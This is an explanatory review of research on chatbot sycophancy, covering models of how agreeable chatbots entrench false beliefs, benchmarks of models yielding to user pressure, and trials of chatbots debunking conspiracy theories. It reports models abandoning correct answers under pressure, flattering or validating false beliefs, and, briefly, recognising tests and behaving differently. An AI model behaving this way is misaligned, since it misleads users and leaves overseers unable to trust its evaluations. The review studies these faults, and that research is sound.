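The tipping point rises as sycophancy falls. It is about 92% at π = 0.5, and below π = 0.42 there is no tipping point, so even a user who is 99% sure of the falsehood tends to lose that certainty if she keeps talking. Chandra and colleagues still count her as having spiralled, because they record whether a user ever reaches 99%, not whether she stays there. Some of the spirals they find at low sycophancy rates are therefore temporary false certainty rather than entrenchment. But their simulated user never stops asking questions. If real users lose interest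 once they feel certain, as the timing hypothesis predicts, false certainty that would have passed becomes permanent.

Chandra and colleagues limited each round to two facts for convenience, which also makes the factual chatbot look safer than it would with more facts to choose from. With five, it finds a true fact favouring the falsehood 92% of the time, and a tipping point appears once π exceeds 19% instead of 42%. A chatbot that searches the web has far more than five. Restricting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements therefore protects users less the more facts it can choose from.

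Exact knowledge of the chatbot's habits would solve the problem. Suppose a user knows that her chatbot is a factual sycophant, that it always validates and that it has two facts to choose from. When it agrees with her, she should multiply her odds by only 1.3, because it would probably have found a fact in her favour even if she were wrong (the chance is 84% if she is right and 64% if she is wrong). When it disagrees, she should divide her odds by 2.25, because neither fact supported her (36% if she is wrong and 16% if she is right). She then moves towards the truth on average. This requires giving unwelcome facts more weight than welcome ones, whereas motivated reasoners give them less.

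### Users who discount unwelcome facts

Chandra and colleagues leave motive out of their model on purpose, to show that even a perfectly rational user is at risk. A simple way to add it is to multiply the weight of each unwelcome fact, measured in log-odds, by a number *w*. An unbiased user has *w* = 1, and a user who ignores everything unwelcome has *w* = 0. Suppose that the woman with the headaches leans towards blaming the meter, the meter is harmless, and her chatbot is impartial and accurate. The average change in her log-odds per fact, in the direction of the falsehood, is

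$$(0.4 - 0.6\,w)\,\ln 1.5$$

which is positive whenever *w* is below 2/3. If she gives unwelcome facts less than two-thirds of their proper weight, she will on average grow surer that the meter is to blame, even though the chatbot neither lies nor flatters her. The same discount makes her harder to correct. Twelve net facts took a neutral user to 99%, and at *w* = 1/2 it would take 24 unwelcome ones to undo them.

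The user's bias and the chatbot's sycophancy also add up, so together they can entrench a falsehood even when neither is severe. If a quarter of the chatbot's replies come from a factual sycophant with two facts, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.85, which puts a user with only a mild bias at risk.

Rabin and Schrag analysed a similar bias long before chatbots existed. Their agent receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true, each correct with probability θ. When a signal goes against the hypothesis she currently favours, she misreads it as support with probability *q*, and does not know that she does this. In every other respect she follows Bayes' rule. They prove that she can end up permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis, even after infinitely many signals, if

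$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

The threshold is one in six when signals are right 60% of the time, as in Chandra and colleagues' model. An agent who starts out neutral and misreads a quarter of unwelcome signals ends up certain of the falsehood 18% of the time, and one who misreads half does so 34% of the time. If she starts out 60% sure of the falsehood, these chances rise to 32% and 72%.

Rabin and Schrag show that with any amount of this bias, an agent who starts with a false belief will almost surely keep it if the signals are weak enough. A headache on a given evening is a very weak signal about a smart meter, so the woman may learn nothing from years of such evenings. Rabin and Schrag also find that someone who has only recently changed her mind is likely to be less sure of her new view than she should be, because she misread some of the evidence for it while she held the old one.

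Rabin and Schrag mention a variant in which the agent overlooks unwelcome evidence instead of misreading it, and they expect the same qualitative results. On average, overlooking a share *q* of unwelcome facts has the same effect as setting *w* to 1 − *q*, so faults in the user and faults in the chatbot can be compared on one scale. The table gives the level at which each fault, on its own, makes a false belief held with near certainty grow stronger on average. The Rabin and Schrag threshold comes from their paper, and the others are further calculations from the same parameters.

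| Fault | Level at which a false belief sustains itself |
|---|---|
| User misreads unwelcome facts as support | More than 17% of them |
| Chatbot invents support for the user's view | More than 17% of replies |
| User overlooks unwelcome facts | More than 33% of them |
| Chatbot selects the more agreeable of two true facts | More than 42% of replies |

The top two levels are equal because in both cases the user counts a fact for the wrong side, whether the chatbot invents a supporting study or she misreads an opposing one as supportive. Overlooking a fact only leaves it out of the count, so it takes twice as much overlooking to do the same harm.

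### Evidence made from the user's own guess

In the models so far, the user usually gets at least a little information about the real world. Batista and Griffiths consider a chatbot that responds with examples of the user's guess. Suppose she has seen initial evidence *d*₀ and holds a belief *p*(*h* | *d*₀) in each possible hypothesis *h*. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*, which she picks with probability proportional to her belief in it. The chatbot then sends an example *d*₁ of the kind she would see if *h*\* were true, and she treats it as independent evidence.

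To find out whether this brings her closer to the truth, they average her new belief over every hypothesis she might have named and every example she might have received:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0,d_1)\big] = \sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \; \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule, and the sum after it is the probability that the chatbot sends *d*₁. Because the chatbot generates examples from the user's own beliefs, this sum is identical to the fraction's denominator, and the two cancel. The probabilities of all possible examples add up to one, so only the user's original belief is left. On average she has learned nothing, and the same holds for every later round.

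An individual user, however, sees one example after another that fits her guess, and she becomes more confident in it. If 1,000 users each give the true explanation a 30% chance and a false one 70%, then after a long conversation of this kind about 300 of them will be nearly certain of the truth and about 700 nearly certain of the falsehood. The average belief in the truth will still be 30%. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the real world instead, the evidence would have favoured the true explanation for all 1,000.

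Even if all the chatbot's examples are genuine and its stated confidence in each one is perfectly accurate, it can still mislead the user if she doesn't know that it looked only for examples that fit her hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a variant of the 2-4-6 puzzle.

### A loop that runs through many users

Companies also train chatbots on what users write and prefer, so a belief can pass from users to a model and back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one chatbot and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same number. Each user takes her own noisy measurements. In every round, the chatbot pools the users' current beliefs and reports the result, which the users combine with their measurements as if it were independent information.

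It is not independent, because it already contains their own earlier beliefs. Someone who tells a friend a rumour, and later hears it from the friend and counts that as confirmation, makes the same mistake. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's stated belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users are certain to miss the truth if

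$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

and certain to reach it otherwise. The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on one round trip. It leaves each user on the weight λ₁, joins that of the other *N* − 2 users, and returns with the weight λ₂. When the factor is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the users' own measurements accumulate only at a steady rate. Early random errors are then amplified faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

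This threshold looks low, but Qiu and colleagues point out that a large *N* does not guarantee lock-in, because people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and model abilities that do not depend on human opinion work against lock-in. In practice, the loop also runs much more slowly than a conversation, because a company has to retrain a model before the model can absorb users' new beliefs.

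Their empirical evidence is mixed. In a simulation, 100 agents repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the agents' opinions on a controversial topic. Opinions converged towards an extreme on all four topics tested, but the same small language model played both the agents and the authority, so the result is weak evidence about people. They also analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could examine, though when they followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline. Less varied messages also need not mean false beliefs, since people can converge on the truth or use a chatbot for fewer things.

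### Testing the assumptions

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model knows exactly how strong each fact is as evidence. Real users often have to infer this from how the chatbot presents the fact, and a confident tone can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a user treats each fact as shifting the odds by a factor of 3 when the correct factor is 1.5. She now needs only 5 more facts for a falsehood than against it to become 99% sure of it, and the chance that an impartial chatbot will at some point make her that sure rises from under 1% to about 13%. If she keeps asking, though, she eventually sees enough facts supporting the truth to correct her belief. In these models, overstated evidence makes false certainty more common, while sycophancy and bias make it last. A chatbot that expressed the right amount of confidence would make false certainty less common, but its sycophancy or bias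 could still make that certainty last.

The simulated user also, unrealistically, has no other sources of information. Suppose she is nearly certain of the falsehood and her chatbot is a factual sycophant that always validates and has two facts to choose from. Every 100 replies give her a net 28 facts for the falsehood, while every 100 impartial facts from elsewhere give her a net 20 for the truth. She would need about 1.4 outside facts per reply to cancel the chatbot's effect, or 5 if the chatbot invented its facts. These figures assume that she weighs outside facts fairly. If her *w* is below 2/3, impartial outside reading strengthens her false belief.

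Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build a model in which evidence competes directly with validation. They track a user's log-odds *H* in favour of the delusional view with an equation that, leaving out random noise, is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - \Theta(H) - k_s\,\mu$$

Here *a* is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much she likes flattery. Θ pulls her back towards her natural level of belief, *μ* is how genuine the chatbot's sources are, and *k*ₛ is how much weight she gives them. Without evidence, a user with no initial leaning stays undecided if the feedback is weak. Once *a* passes a critical value, the undecided state becomes unstable, and she moves towards strong belief on one side or the other. Sufficiently strong and genuine evidence can then bring her back from the false side.

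That way out fails if the chatbot chooses its sources to suit her. Ghosh and colleagues represent this by making *μ* proportional to −*H*, which turns the evidence term into extra feedback. The more importance she gives to cited sources, the more entrenched her belief becomes. They suggest that users start several separate conversations on the same question, each leaning slightly in a different direction, and see whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence. Their equation is a sketch of how such a system could behave, though. They do not fit it to data, and they assume that belief is pulled back towards a natural level.

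The models are optimistic in one respect. They assume only two possibilities, so a sycophantic chatbot supports the truth whenever the user doubts the falsehood. But the woman's headaches could have a dozen causes, and if she abandons the meter theory, she may adopt an equally false theory about her mattress. Batista and Griffiths derive a 90% chance that someone who starts with ten equally plausible explanations, one of them true, ends up convinced of a false one.

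Users may also expect sycophancy and allow for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a simple model in which people who correctly anticipate a chatbot's slant can subtract it and recover the underlying information, so only unexpected sycophancy misleads them. Their experiment with 1,500 participants gives this some support. The chatbot's advice was clearly slanted towards what participants were already inclined to do, yet it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, though a version made more sycophantic did so less. Chandra and colleagues' informed user is worse off than the people in this model because she has to learn the chatbot's slant from the same replies she is using to learn about the world. Subtracting the slant also recovers nothing if the chatbot has invented every supporting fact.

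Most of these models treat the sycophancy rate as fixed, but users' habits may help determine it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants to hide that its chatbot is less reliable on the user's topic than advertised. The chatbot's answers are numbers, such as risk estimates. A highly reliable chatbot would depend less on common assumptions, so its answers would often be far from what the user expected. If users check all answers equally often, the company therefore does best by exaggerating how far its answers are from users' expectations, which is the opposite of sycophancy. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe, because those answers are less likely to be checked. Motivated reasoners already check mainly unwelcome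 answers. In this model, that habit gives companies a reason to supply sycophancy even when users do not reward agreement, although Cheng and Reshidi derive the incentive from assumptions about what companies want and do not observe companies acting on it.

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot also has no memory and responds only to the user's latest opinion. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to chat logs from 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots, and estimated how much each message endorsing a delusion raised the odds of later ones. On average, the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones, at 1.09 log-odds units, which is about a tripling of the odds. The chatbot's influence on the user averaged 0.38 units, and the user's influence on the chatbot averaged 0.24. These figures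 describe the order in which messages tended to appear, in logs from people who mostly felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they cannot prove that one message caused another. But if the pattern is causal, training a chatbot not to mirror the user's latest message would not be enough, because it could keep repeating a falsehood it endorsed earlier in the conversation.

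## Tests of how models err, hedge and yield to users

The formal models take a chatbot's sycophancy rate as given. To measure it, researchers ask the chatbot each question twice, once on its own and once with a user's opinion attached, and compare the answers.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open-weight models on exam questions with four options. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to each question, always naming a wrong option. On average, the models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time, and even the most resistant one did so 46.6% of the time. A model that ignored the added sentence would choose that option 25% of the time if it guessed at random, and about 13% of the time if it got 60% of the questions right and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options.

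A model's error rate therefore depends on what the user already thinks, and a test that leaves out the user's opinion measures the rate only for people who have none. The user's credentials had little effect on these models, whose agreement rates differed by at most 4.4% between self-described beginners and professors. Phrasing had a larger effect, as agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the message introduced the opinion with "I believe" than when it attributed the opinion to someone else.

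Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the model the user's opinion takes effect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can work out which answer it would give if it stopped at a given layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a preference for the right answer normally emerged around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt included the user's opinion, that preference never became strong, and the model came to favor the user's option. When the researchers copied the model's internal state from the plain question into the version with the opinion, agreement with the user fell by 36%, which shows that these internal differences help cause the agreement. So the model does not seem to work out the right answer and then withhold it. If larger models behave the same way, asking one how sure it is may not reveal a suppressed right answer.

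### Challenging an answer

Other tests challenge an answer the model has already given. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The challenges had four levels. *FIGS* (2026) lists these as contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation, each added to the ones before. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, or from wrong to right, in 58.2% of cases, and Fanous and colleagues counted both kinds of change as sycophancy.

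Three-quarters of those changes were improvements. Wrong answers became right in 43.5% of all cases, and right answers became wrong in 14.7%. *FIGS* objects that the overall score of 58.2% gives the same label to models that give in to pressure and models that accept a valid correction. That score is therefore a poor estimate of how often models endorse falsehoods under pressure.

But 14.7% is too low an estimate of how often the models gave up a right answer, because it is a share of all cases, including those that began with a wrong answer. At least 43.5% of cases began with a wrong answer, so at most 56.5% began with a right one. The models therefore gave up at least 26% of the right answers that Fanous and colleagues challenged.

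Even the improvements can be suspect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reran the test on other models, using a language model to write the challenges and invent support for them whether the user was right or wrong. Ideally, a chatbot would accept a correct conclusion and reject the invented support, but the score records only whether the final answer is correct. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* comes closer to measuring what users need by testing whether a model accepts correct suggestions and resists wrong ones.

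Ignorance does not fully explain why models yield to users. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models often defer when a user objects in a follow-up message, but are better at picking the stronger of two answers when they see both side by side.

A chatbot can also support a false belief without giving a false answer. If the woman with the headaches asks how to make the power company remove the meter that is making her ill, a chatbot that accurately explains the complaints procedure accepts her premise without stating it. SycEval would not detect this, nor would it detect undeserved praise that accompanies a correct answer. The ELEPHANT benchmark, described in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), covers some of these cases by counting how often a model validates the user's feelings and perspective, avoids clear guidance, or uncritically adopts the user's framing.

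### Training a model to be warm

A company can make a model more sycophantic without intending to. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) is the published version of the warmth study mentioned earlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the results and compared each with its original version on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

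The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.) The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
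| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |

These figures come from several separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. Still, about two-thirds of the 11-point gap for users who stated a false belief also appeared for users who stated none. Warmth training mostly made the models err more often for everyone, like Assistant A in the first section. It also added some errors that matched the user's belief, like those of Assistant B.

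To test whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point gap only to 7.0. On standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, four of the five warm models did about as well as before, so a company relying on such tests could have released these models without noticing a problem.

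Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice, and that companies may use more sophisticated training. But a user who writes about her headaches late at night is likely to send this kind of message.

### Scoring confidence

A chatbot that repeats a user's mistake can do less harm if it also signals doubt. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to each answer, or by asking it whether an answer is true and reading the probability it assigns to "true". They can also ask it for a percentage, or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high" that they convert into a number, and only these two kinds of response resemble what a user would see.

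The usual score is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, by stated confidence, often ten bins that are each ten points wide. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, then average the gaps, weighting each bin *B* by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

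Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses just three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.11, the sum of the last column. The model is overconfident in the first two rows and underconfident in the third, and both add to the ECE. But overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out, so Assistant B from the first section has an ECE of zero.

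*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the calibration of six open-weight models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 0.13. Putting the questions in a chat format raised ECE by almost another 0.03.

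Real models can come close to giving every answer the same confidence, as Assistant B does. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) shows that a model's confidence scores can cluster at the top of the scale. One small model was certain so often that any cut-off that accepted enough of its true answers also accepted at least 24% of its false ones.

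### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are overconfident in their own earlier statements. They showed each model a question with a possible answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or as something the user supplied. They tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers they attributed to the model were wrong.

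The models were more confident when the answer was supposedly theirs. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for the six open-weight models and for GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested.

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from a scale | 26.8 | 22.2 |

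Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total ranged from 135% to 243% for the user's answers and from 198% to 315% for the model's own, depending on the method.

A model could trust its own answers more than a user's and still defer to users, because the tests for these two faults measure different things. A sycophancy test lets the user's opinion influence which answer the model gives, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fixed the answer and asked only for a rating. The two faults could also occur in sequence. If the woman suggests that the meter is to blame and the chatbot agrees, the claim becomes part of the chatbot's own message. When she then asks whether it is sure, it may give her suggestion the same extra confidence it gives its own answers. The experiment did not test this sequence, but it would fit the chat logs that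 Mehta and colleagues analysed, in which the chatbots' own earlier messages had the strongest influence on their later ones.

The totals above 100% show that the user's answers also got too much credit. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that when a model has little information about a subject, it may rate a claim as more credible just because someone has mentioned it. In their example, a model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% chance to the claim that he was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They tested this on trivia questions by adding up a model's confidence in competing answers. The total tended to be higher for questions the model had answered incorrectly.

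Their remedy has the model think of rival answers, rate each one separately and divide each rating by the total, which turns the two 60% ratings into 50% each. The full method also checks how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. On two sets of short factual questions, it lowered ECE by 0.08 and 0.09 compared with the best alternative.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simpler method, presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it and then asking the model to rate it. An ordinary user could try this by pasting a chatbot's answer into a new conversation, though the results of Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that she should not introduce it with "I believe". These methods can make the model's stated confidence more accurate. Experiments on showing uncertainty address the separate question of whether users respond sensibly to it.

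### What the user believes and what is true

To correct a belief without dismissing the person who holds it, a chatbot has to track both what the person believes and whether it is true. Suzgun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", but models answered "no" more often when X was false than when it was true.

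In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim replied in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* that the result depends on the verb. They ran the test on ten open-weight models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "believe", the models' accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

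Nguyen and Salim argue that the models can report what a user believes but mistake the task for checking whether the claim is true. About 43% of the reasoning traces in a sample showed this mistake. On false claims, those traces led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think", while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

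This fault is nearly the reverse of sycophancy, because the model overrides what the user has said about herself to dispute the claim. It also became more common when users expressed complete certainty. The five largest models did well at stated confidence levels from 0% to 80%, but at 100% their accuracy on false claims fell by 18% to 48%. This is not clearly a defect in practice, because someone who is completely certain of a falsehood may be the person who most needs a fact-check. Nguyen and Salim warn that the instruction that improves scores on their test could also suppress legitimate corrections. They did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

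### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have had several successors, so their scores describe the chatbots of 2024 and are not a guide to those of late 2026. Developers report progress since then. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, from April, did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to its system card. Those measures included resisting false premises and pressure to give in. But comparisons with earlier models do not show how often the new ones are still wrong or still yield to users.

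Outsiders can also find such results hard to assess. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and left out even the number of questions, which readers need to judge how precise an error rate is. An error rate of 5% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, whereas on 10,000 questions the range is about 4.6% to 5.4%.

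Test results are also harder to interpret because models sometimes recognise that they are taking a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a September update to its alignment section, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. An exam question that starts with "I believe the right answer is B" looks a lot like a test. A model that noticed this might resist the false suggestion there but still accept one from a worried user in a long conversation.

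### A pull towards the experts

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis for the Financial Times, suggests that chatbots nudge people towards more moderate positions, closer to those of experts. All the popular chatbots he tested on questions about policy and society did this. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. He reports that the result held after he accounted for sycophancy, and even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

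Language models, not people, played the users in these conversations. The opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. James Rosen-Birch describes the rest of the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). The simulated users, half of them with instructions about what to believe, discussed political subjects with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's new opinion by weighting the original position at 80% and the chatbot's at 20%.

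Rosen-Birch accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but this is inconsistent with the article's own account. His objection to the averaging is stronger, because the formula makes every hardliner more moderate unless the chatbot is at least as extreme. On a scale from 0 to 10, if a user is at 10 and a chatbot's unprompted position is 5, the formula moves the user to 9. If the chatbot panders by moving a fifth of the way towards the user, to 6, the user still moves to 9.2. If it moves four-fifths of the way, to 9, the user moves to 9.8.

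The analysis does show that the chatbots took less extreme positions than hardliners, even when the chatbots knew whom they were talking to. This is compatible with sycophancy, because a chatbot can lean towards each user and still remain closer to the centre than the most extreme users. That would also explain why slanted advice brought people closer together in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. However, moderate opinions on policy are not necessarily true, and a chatbot with a settled position on immigration may have none on what is causing one woman's headaches.

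An average of positions also leaves out certainty. If the chatbot takes exactly the user's position, the formula gives no change, whereas in the formal models agreement makes her more certain. The 20% is an assumption about how far people move. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science* in which people talked to models instructed to persuade them. Ordinary chatbots usually have no such instructions, and their users may move by less than a fifth, or not at all.

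## Experiments in which a chatbot argues against a false belief

In a debunking dialogue, researchers instruct a chatbot to argue against a false or unsupported belief that the user holds. These trials test entrenchment more directly than most experiments on correction, because participants already hold the beliefs being challenged. They also test whether a detailed rebuttal of believers' own reasons can weaken their belief in a conspiracy theory, which is where the two accounts of conspiracy belief differ.

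### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

The best-known trials come from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024. In two experiments, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people whose answer described a conspiracy theory and who rated it at 50 or above, which left 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, by the corrected count.

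About 60% of them then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about their theory. The model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the belief. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. The control group had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then rated the original sentence again.

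The control group is needed to account for regression to the mean. Some people will have qualified for the experiment with an unusually high rating, and would give a lower one the second time whatever they discussed in between. In the original article's figures, belief in the first experiment fell by 21% of its starting level in the treated group and by 1% in the control group. In the second experiment, it fell by 19% and 3%. The treated group's belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second.

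News reports usually gave the effect as "20%", meaning 20% of the starting rating. Someone who began at 80 would end at 64, still inclined to believe the theory.

Costello and his co-authors contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. The ratings did not differ significantly on either occasion from those given straight after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original beliefs. The effect lasted much longer than the effect of Barack Obama's birth certificate on belief in the rumour about his birthplace. This may be because the chatbot mainly offered alternative explanations of the events, or because people rarely hear new claims about subjects such as the Moon landing.

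The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that they did not cover. Average belief in 15 other well-known theories fell by about 3 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treated group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims, taken from example conversations on different subjects, and rated 127 true and one misleading. In about 1% of cases, participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The conversation did not significantly reduce belief in these, but the group was so small that the estimate is compatible with a large change in either direction. This result is therefore poor evidence that the method leaves true beliefs intact.

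### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal evaluates them. According to Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had learned that others had trouble reproducing some of the published values. They investigated and found that the analysis code did not apply the screening rules described in the article, and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The authors gave the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

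In the accepted manuscript, Costello and colleagues give inconsistent sample sizes for the first experiment. They write in one place that they included 72.2% of 1,055 participants, which is 762 people, and in another that they included 774.

On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to the article's public archive. The number of believers in the main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, counting only those with ratings from both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract in the archive still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The researchers deposited the archive themselves, so it does not show whether *Science* has completed its evaluation or published a correction. The point estimates given above are the original ones and may change slightly.

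New experiments are better evidence than a reanalysis of the same data, because an error in merging the original data cannot affect them. Brendan Nyhan, whose early experiments gave rise to the backfire idea, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article gives no effect sizes for these experiments. Several later trials have also found the effect, although most involved members of the original team.

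### What carries the effect

A conversation with a chatbot combines evidence, politeness, fluent writing, length and the apparent neutrality of a machine. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which of these matter by randomly assigning 1,290 believers to the original conversation or to one of seven versions that each changed one feature. All eight versions used GPT-4.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
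|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the chatbot to inform instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Told the chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left the participant's own evidence out of the rated sentence | 13.3 |
| Took the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 10.3 |
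| Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported a null result when the chatbot argued without evidence, while the later version reports a small but statistically significant fall in belief. Part of that fall may be regression to the mean, because this experiment had no control conversation.

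The chatbot in that version still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In 91% of conversations its first message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as those who died on September 11, but these appeals achieved little.

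The brief version used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, mostly by leaving out friendly and rhetorical material, yet belief fell at least as much. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on overwhelming people with text.

The features in the other rows could still make a difference despite the similar results, because each comparison could reliably detect only a gap of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. Debate framing, for example, could reduce the effect by 3 points without the experiment showing it. The version without evidence removed several things at once, including facts, cited sources and logical argument, so it can't show which of them people need.

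In a second experiment with GPT-5.2 and 903 believers, Costello and colleagues tested whether the back-and-forth matters. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, by 11.8 points after a single message written for that participant, and by 1.4 points after a conversation on an unrelated subject. They estimate that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a range of 58% to 101%. A chatbot may therefore have an advantage over a pamphlet mainly because it answers each person's own reasons, which it can do in its first reply.

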